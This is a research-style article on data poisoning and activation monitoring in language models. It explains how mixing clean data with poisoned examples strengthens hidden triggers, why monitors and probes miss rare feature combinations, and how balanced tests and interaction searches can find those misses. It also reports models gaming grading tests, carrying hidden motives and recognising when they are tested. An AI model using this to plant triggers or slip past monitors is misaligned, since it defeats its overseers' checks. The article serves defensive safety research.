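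In their clearest example, a harmless one, they told one copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contain no German. A second copy trained only on these lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for users with other names or no name, the resulting model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training on Michael's lists alone still produced no German answers when they used as many steps as their largest mixture of the two kinds of lists required.

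With a fixed total of 30,000 lists, the rate was zero when the lists were all clean or all poisoned, and peaked at 58.7% in between. If each list had a fixed effect, this pattern could not occur, because replacing clean lists with poisoned ones would always push the rate in the same direction.

The table compares training on poisoned data alone with training on a mixture. All the rates are for inputs that contain the trigger.

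| Learned behavior | Poisoned data alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Answering in German, Qwen3-8B | 0% | 72.0% |
| Writing like someone from the 19th century, Qwen3-8B | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Misreading digits as 7, small image classifier | 9.8% | 60.5% |
| Misaligned answers, Qwen3-8B | 6.7% | 15.7% |

The second row comes from training on outdated bird names. It shows that the effect does not require a teacher model that secretly passes on a trait.

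The last row shows the effect that matters most for safety, which is also the smallest. The poisoned examples paired an inoculation prompt with an assistant gaming the test used to grade its work. The clean examples were the original model's own answers to similar tasks under a normal prompt. The original model's misalignment rate was 4.3%, and the poisoned data alone added little to it. The mixture had the same total number of examples as the poisoned data alone, with only a fifth as many poisoned ones, yet it more than doubled the rate. Under the normal prompt, the rate stayed at 4.5%.

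The clean data had to resemble the poisoned data. The misalignment rate was 9.7% when general instructions replaced the clean data and 6.0% when math problems did. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions eliminated the German answers.

Clarke and colleagues tested only small models. Clean data is not always necessary, since in one run Gemma 3 4B learned to answer Michael in German from 100,000 poisoned lists alone.

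### An additive model whose training data interact

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a regression that has two inputs:

trait = w₁ × task + w₂ × trigger

In the German experiment, the task is continuing a list and the trigger is the name Michael. Every poisoned example contains both, so the data do not determine which one should be linked to the trait. Training favors small changes to the model, and the task involves much more of the activation than a single name does, so a smaller weight on the task is enough to fit the data. The trait therefore becomes linked to the task, and the model responds normally when Michael later asks for a story.

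The clean examples contain the task without the trait, which pushes w₁ toward zero. To fit the poisoned examples as well, the model has to put the weight on the name. The fraction of the trait that then appears in ordinary conversations with Michael is

L = 1 / [1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c)]

Here nₚ and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely their tasks match. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists putting weight on the task and on the trigger. Clarke and colleagues use a = 50 and c = 1,500 as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is 0.03. Adding 5,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 0.63, and adding 100,000 raises it to 0.76. If the clean examples are unrelated, L stays at 0.03.

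The regression is additive in its inputs because the task and the trigger each contribute a fixed amount to the trait. But the two sets of training examples interact, since each changes what the model can learn from the other. Finding an additive model therefore does not rule out strong interactions in the training data.

This also suggests how the evidence for a shared direction and for interaction could be compatible. During training, combinations of examples determine which contexts the model connects to a bad persona. When someone uses the model, earlier layers may detect such a context, perhaps from several cues at once, as in sleeper agents, and move the activation along the persona direction. Later layers then respond to the activation's position along that direction, whatever moved it. But Clarke and colleagues and Dubiński and colleagues based their main results on the models' answers,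 so it is still a hypothesis that their triggers act through the shared direction.

Results from another model are consistent with the regression. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on 6,000 conversations that all contained risky financial advice and a trigger. Without contrasting examples, the misalignment spread well beyond prompts with the trigger. The model's narrowness score, which is higher when the trigger confines the behavior better, averaged 19.9. A training penalty that preserved the model's default persona raised the score to between 57 and 65 for the four triggers tested, while misalignment with the trigger present stayed about the same. The penalty apparently had the same effect as clean data, which trains the model how to behave when the trigger is absent.

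Different kinds of bad data may interact too, but the evidence is less clear because the sign of the interaction depends on how one measures misalignment. Nadaf trained a model on a fixed amount of bad data from four subjects and compared it with a sum of the weight changes from four models, each trained on bad data from one subject. The mixture increased the log-probability of misaligned answers by 12.6 more than the sum did. On a measure that also subtracts the log-probability of aligned answers, the mixture scored 9.2 lower than the sum.

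### Screening the data or watching the model

Many methods for screening training data score each example separately. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) tested an additive model in which each group of training examples changes the predicted behavior by a fixed amount. For models that learned factual associations, the additive model explained 58% of the variance between training sets, and a model with interactions explained 67%. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) also notes that adding up the influence of single examples mismeasures a group's effect.

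A good additive fit would not make the scores safe to use. Suppose a backdoor forms only when a training set includes both the poisoned group and the clean group, and each group is in half of the training sets. This is the "both present" rule, so the additive model explains two thirds of the variance, but it gives the clean group the same positive score as the poisoned group. A developer who discarded high-scoring data would remove both groups. A developer who tested the poisoned group by training on it alone would find nothing wrong.

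The effect of data can also depend on what the model already believes. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained a model to accept false versions of 12 recent events. One dataset contained instructions to assert the false version, and the other described a world in which it was true. The first dataset caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 events, apparently because the model kept believing the truth while stating the false version. Two content filters flagged at most 2.2% of either dataset, although they caught at least 76% of openly harmful advice.

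Chen and colleagues proposed screening data by measuring how far it moves the original model's activations along persona vectors. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tried this on the same two datasets. The scores indicated that both contained falsehoods, but were too similar to show which dataset would do more damage.

Screening by subject has a similar weakness. In experiments by Vetter and colleagues, the subject of the training text made a difference mainly when the text was also in question-and-answer form. They collected web documents that strongly activated persona features, many of them about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on cleaned-up versions of these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, and neither did fine-tuning on random documents. After fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote based on the collected documents, up to 10.4% of Gemma 3's answers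 were misaligned, compared with 4.0% for questions and answers based on random documents.

Examining the trained model makes it unnecessary to predict these interactions, because its weights already reflect the whole dataset. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when 5% of the training data was bad. On their test questions, misalignment did not appear until the share of bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on coding tests, although that model scored zero on the main misalignment test.

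This early warning came from averaging the feature over a set of test questions. If a model adopts a bad persona only in certain contexts, an average over ordinary questions could look normal. Auditors can reduce the risk of missing the persona by including prompts that resemble each part of the training data, as Dubiński and colleagues did with Python strings and fishing trips. A monitor that reads activations during use has an advantage because the trigger is in the prompt whenever the persona causes harm. But if the monitor tracks only a few features, it can still miss misalignment that runs along other directions, as may have happened when misalignment returned in the experiments by Ustaomeroglu and Qu.

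## How to test a monitor for missed interactions

A monitor can have excellent average results and still miss the most harmful messages, because those messages may be rare. To find these misses, developers have to create rare combinations of conditions themselves instead of waiting for them to appear in ordinary traffic.

### Why overall fit is the wrong test

Suppose that the harmfulness of a message depends on three independent factors. C is present in half of all messages and adds 1. A and B are each present in 1% of messages and do nothing separately, but together they add 5:

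harm = C + 5AB

A yes-or-no factor with frequency p and effect e adds e² × p(1 − p) to the variance. For C this is 0.25. A and B occur together in one message in 10,000, so the pair adds 25 × 0.0001, or 0.0025. The pair therefore accounts for about 1% of the variance, although its effect is five times as large as C's.

An additive model fitted to ordinary traffic therefore explains 99% of the variance. It gives C a weight of 1 and A and B weights of 0.05 each, because a message with A almost never contains B. If a message contains A and B but not C, the model predicts a harm of 0.10, but the true harm is 5. Any alarm threshold low enough to catch this message would also flag every message that contains C, which is half the traffic.

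Adding the product of A and B would raise the explained variance from 99% to 100%, but a service with a million messages a day would receive about 100 that contain both. A developer who looked only at explained variance might reasonably leave the product out. Average accuracy and AUROC can also stay high when a monitor misses the interaction, if the combination makes up a small share of the harmful test examples.

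### A balanced test

According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), a guide from the UK's AI Security Institute, the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. Developers can look for one kind of limit, a missed interaction, with a test like this:

1. Name the behavior and the scale. The behavior might be writing insecure code, measured as a probability or in log-odds. It is best to choose the scale before seeing any results, since changing it can create or remove an interaction.
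2. Choose the factors, such as the topic, the language, the format of the answer and the user's stated purpose.
3. Write prompts for every combination, so that each factor is present in half of them. Use several wordings for each combination, or the test may measure the wording instead.
4. Fit an additive model and a pairwise model to the behavior, and do the same for the monitor's score.
5. Compare the two models on combinations left out of the fitting, and then on prompts from another source.
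6. Set the alarm threshold on ordinary traffic, for example where it flags 1% of harmless messages. Report the share of harmful cases that the monitor misses, separately for each combination.

The fourth step covers both the behavior and the score so that they can be compared. If the behavior depends on a combination of features and the score does not, the monitor may be missing that combination. But a weighted sum can sometimes detect that both features are present by counting them, so only the miss rates in the last step can show whether the monitor misses the combination.

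The fifth step needs more than two factors. Two factors have four combinations, and a pairwise model has four coefficients, so it fits them perfectly and leaves nothing to test. Six factors have 64 combinations, while the pairwise model has only 22 coefficients, and each pair occurs together in 16 of the 64. Researchers can therefore leave out a quarter of the combinations and usually still estimate every pair. The test is worth repeating with different combinations left out. When Ma and colleagues did this for dictionary features, the pairwise model's advantage held in all 20 repetitions.

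The number of combinations doubles with each added factor and reaches 1,024 with ten. A random sample is then enough to fit a pairwise model, which has only 56 coefficients for ten factors.

The balanced prompts are a poor guide to the false alarm rate, which depends on how common each harmless combination is in real use. The threshold therefore has to come from ordinary traffic. Miss rates are also imprecise when groups are small. If a monitor misses none of 100 harmful prompts with a certain combination, its true miss rate could still be as high as 3%.

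What the design gains is precision. Two factors that each occur in 1% of messages meet once in 10,000 natural prompts but in a quarter of the balanced ones. The four-term formula for an interaction adds and subtracts four group averages, so if the outcome is equally noisy in every group, the variance of the estimate is

σ² × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + 1/n₃ + 1/n₄)

where σ² is the variance of the noise and the n's are the sizes of the groups. With N prompts, this comes to 16σ²/N in a balanced design and about 10,200σ²/N in natural traffic. A balanced test with 400 prompts is therefore as precise as a sample of about 255,000 natural ones.

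### Finding combinations that nobody suspects

A balanced test covers only the factors that someone thought to include. Sixteen features form 120 pairs, which is manageable, but 16,000 features form about 128 million. If researchers tested all of these at the usual 5% significance level, they would get about 6.4 million false positives even if no features interacted. They can run fewer tests by starting with features that have effects on their own and looking for others that interact with them, as geneticists did in the yeast crosses.

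In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) present a method for finding strong interactions among the parts of a single prompt, such as its words or sentences. They hide many subsets of the parts, run the model on what remains each time and record an output, such as the log-odds that a film review is positive. They write the output as a sum of terms, one for each possible combination of parts. Each part is coded as −1 or +1, depending on whether it is hidden, and the term for a combination is a coefficient times the product of its parts' codes.

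A prompt with 100 parts has about 79 million combinations of up to five parts, too many to estimate one by one. Kang and colleagues assume that only a few terms are large, and that these usually involve fewer than five parts. They choose the subsets so that the terms fall into groups and the results give the total for each group. Since large terms are rare, many groups contain only one large term.

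To identify the term, Kang and colleagues repeat the runs with certain parts switched from hidden to visible or from visible to hidden. The term changes sign only if it contains an odd number of the switched parts, so each repetition shows whether that number is odd or even. They use an error-correcting code to choose which parts to switch, and so need only about 50 repetitions to identify up to five parts out of 1,000.

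The method recovered some interactions that make sense to people. In "Her acting never fails to impress", it found the double negative, while methods that score single words gave "never" and "fails" separate positive scores. In a question-answering task with 128 sentences of context, the strongest three-way interaction was among the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

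Kang and colleagues also studied an error by GPT-4o mini. They changed the trolley problem so that the trolley was heading away from the five people on the track and there was no reason to pull the lever. The model gave the wrong answer 92% of the time. SPEX attributed much of this to an interaction among four words: "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing "trolley" with a synonym made little difference, while replacing all four words nearly eliminated the error. This supports the result but doesn't prove that the four words interact, because replacing only "pulling" and "lever" might have had the same effect. A balanced test, covering every combination of original and replaced words, would need only 16 versions of the prompt.

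SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs for a prompt with 100 parts. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces this number about tenfold by assuming a hierarchy, in which the smaller combinations within an important interaction are also important. The method hides random subsets of the parts, fits boosted trees (a sum of many small decision trees) to the model's outputs, and extracts the interactions from the fitted trees. Each tree tends to split first on a part with a clear effect of its own and then on parts that modify this effect, so the trees find hierarchical interactions quickly.

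The evidence for the assumption comes from 20 examples in sentiment analysis and image captioning. On average, dropping one part from one of the strongest terms left a combination that was also among the strongest terms more than 80% of the time. This figure probably overstates how often the pattern holds for true interactions, because it also counts single parts. Dropping the only part leaves the constant term, so single parts pass automatically as long as that term is large.

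Butler and colleagues also applied the method to attention heads. They switched off 5,000 random subsets of the 96 attention heads in three adjacent layers of Llama 3.1 8B and measured its accuracy on history questions. They preserved more accuracy when they used interactions to choose which heads to remove than when they used an additive model. The heads' effects were mostly additive in the first layers, and interactions were stronger in later ones, mainly among heads in the same layer. Some of these interactions may come from the procedure. When the researchers switched off heads in a layer, they scaled up the output of the others to compensate, so each head's effect depended on how many others remained.

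### What these searches would miss

No published work has tested SPEX or ProxySPEX on monitors, but both could analyze a monitor's score. How well they would find a dangerous combination depends on its form and on whether the prompt contains it.

The hierarchy assumption can hold even when neither part of an interaction has any effect without the other. Suppose that a prompt contains both parts of a trigger, A and B, and the model misbehaves only if both are visible. If researchers independently hide each part half the time, the model misbehaves in half of the runs where A is visible and in none where A is hidden. The terms for A, for B and for their product all have the same size, so boosted trees can find the interaction from its parts.

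The hierarchy assumption fails under the "exactly one present" rule, where neither A nor B has an average effect and only their product remains. Butler and colleagues found that boosted trees performed poorly in a simulation with ten five-part interactions and no smaller ones. SPEX does not need a hierarchy, so it suits such cases better, but it takes roughly ten times as much computation and can fail if many terms are large.

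A more serious limitation is that both methods only hide parts that a prompt already contains, so they can find an interaction between A and B only in a prompt with both. If A and B each occur independently in 1% of traffic, an auditor would have to examine about 10,000 prompts to find one. At 2,000 runs per prompt, that would take 20 million runs. These methods are more practical for a few suspicious prompts, such as those on which a suspect model and a clean copy differ most. Hiding half the words of a prompt also produces strange text, so an interaction found this way needs checking on complete prompts.

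### More varied training data, interaction terms or more probes

When a test shows that a linear probe misses a combination, the simplest remedy is to retrain the probe on the balanced prompts. The table shows the effect in the example with factors A, B and C. Both models are additive and differ only in the data used to fit them.

| Factors present | True harm | Model fitted to ordinary traffic | Model fitted to balanced prompts |
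|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.00 | −1.25 |
| C | 1 | 1.00 | −0.25 |
| A and C | 1 | 1.05 | 2.25 |
| A and B | 5 | 0.10 | 3.75 |
| A, B and C | 6 | 1.10 | 4.75 |

With a threshold of 3, the second model flags every message that contains both A and B, and no others. In balanced data, half of the prompts with A also contain B, so A gets a weight of 2.5 instead of 0.05. However, the second model's overall fit on ordinary traffic is far worse, with an R² of about −5 compared with 0.99 for the first model. Much of this gap comes from a baseline that is 1.25 too low, which doesn't matter for a detector because developers can adjust the threshold to compensate.

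So better data can make interaction terms unnecessary for a conjunction like this one, but the evidence from real probes is mixed. The deception probes of Hollinsworth and colleagues were still improving with more data when they reached the full size of their large, varied training set, while Cooney and colleagues found that more varied examples slightly reduced accuracy.

Retraining cannot help a linear probe detect "exactly one present" if the model has not combined the two conditions at the layer the probe reads. The developer can then try a later layer or add interaction terms, as in the polynomial probes for harmful requests. Training the interaction terms also requires the balanced prompts, because a sample of 100,000 ordinary messages would contain about ten with both A and B, and the weight of the A × B term would depend on those ten.

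Using several targeted probes makes sense when a label such as "deceptive" covers behaviors with different signs, as some results on lying suggest. Each probe can then stay simple, and developers can add a new one without retraining the rest. However, false alarms add up across probes. Ten probes that each flag 1% of harmless messages would together flag almost 10% if their mistakes were independent. Keeping the total at 1% would limit each probe to flagging about 0.1%, so it would miss more of the behavior it is meant to detect.

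### Translating activations into text

All of these remedies require examples of the combination, so someone has to suspect it first. A natural language autoencoder might suggest combinations nobody has suspected, because it translates activations into text without labels. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build one from two modified copies of the model they are studying. The first writes a description of an activation, and the second rebuilds the activation from the description alone. The researchers train both to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original. Their autoencoders recover 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

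Text can express relationships, which an ordinary feature dictionary can't do. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker writing in English. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

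Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the same work, describes a more systematic test. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, which all came from one hidden motive. Auditors identified the motive 12% to 15% of the time with access to the descriptions and less than 3% of the time without them, even when they had other interpretability tools. The descriptions clearly helped, but auditors who had them still failed in at least 85% of attempts.

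The descriptions are often wrong about details. According to one, a prompt contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which it did not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specific claims, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred across neighboring tokens. The weakness on specifics makes the descriptions less useful for finding interactions, because a claim that two particular conditions occurred together is fairly specific. The training may also favor common features over rare ones, for the same reason that overall fit does. A rare combination contributes little to the variance of the activations, so leaving it out of a description barely worsens the average reconstruction.

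The false alarm rate is hard to judge from the published figures. The researchers used the descriptions to detect when Claude Opus 4.6 recognized that it was being tested. They checked 50 tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of them showed a sign of this. They flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from real use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Both were conversations about designing tests, so a keyword seems to have been enough to trigger a false alarm. With only 50 transcripts, the true false alarm rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%.

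In the same measurements, the descriptions contained signs of test awareness for 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, but for less than 1% of ordinary conversations. If a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, the artificial prompts in a balanced test may fail to trigger the behavior the developer is looking for. Basing the prompts on real conversations and changing only the chosen factors should reduce this risk.

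When Anthropic published the method in May 2026, it also took too much compute to use on every token of a long transcript, because the autoencoder writes hundreds of tokens for each activation. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team now focuses more on research likely to help with safety within 18 months, partly because monitoring activations has become more urgent. Newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so a monitor that reads only the written reasoning may miss more.

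For now, natural language autoencoders are better suited to suggesting interactions than to confirming them. In the Russian case, the researchers replaced the word "vodka" in the user's message with "champagne" to check whether "vodka" had caused the switch, and the model still answered in Russian. Developers could check a suggested combination in the same way, by varying each condition in a balanced set of prompts. If the test confirms the interaction, they can use those prompts to train a probe that takes little enough compute to run on every message.
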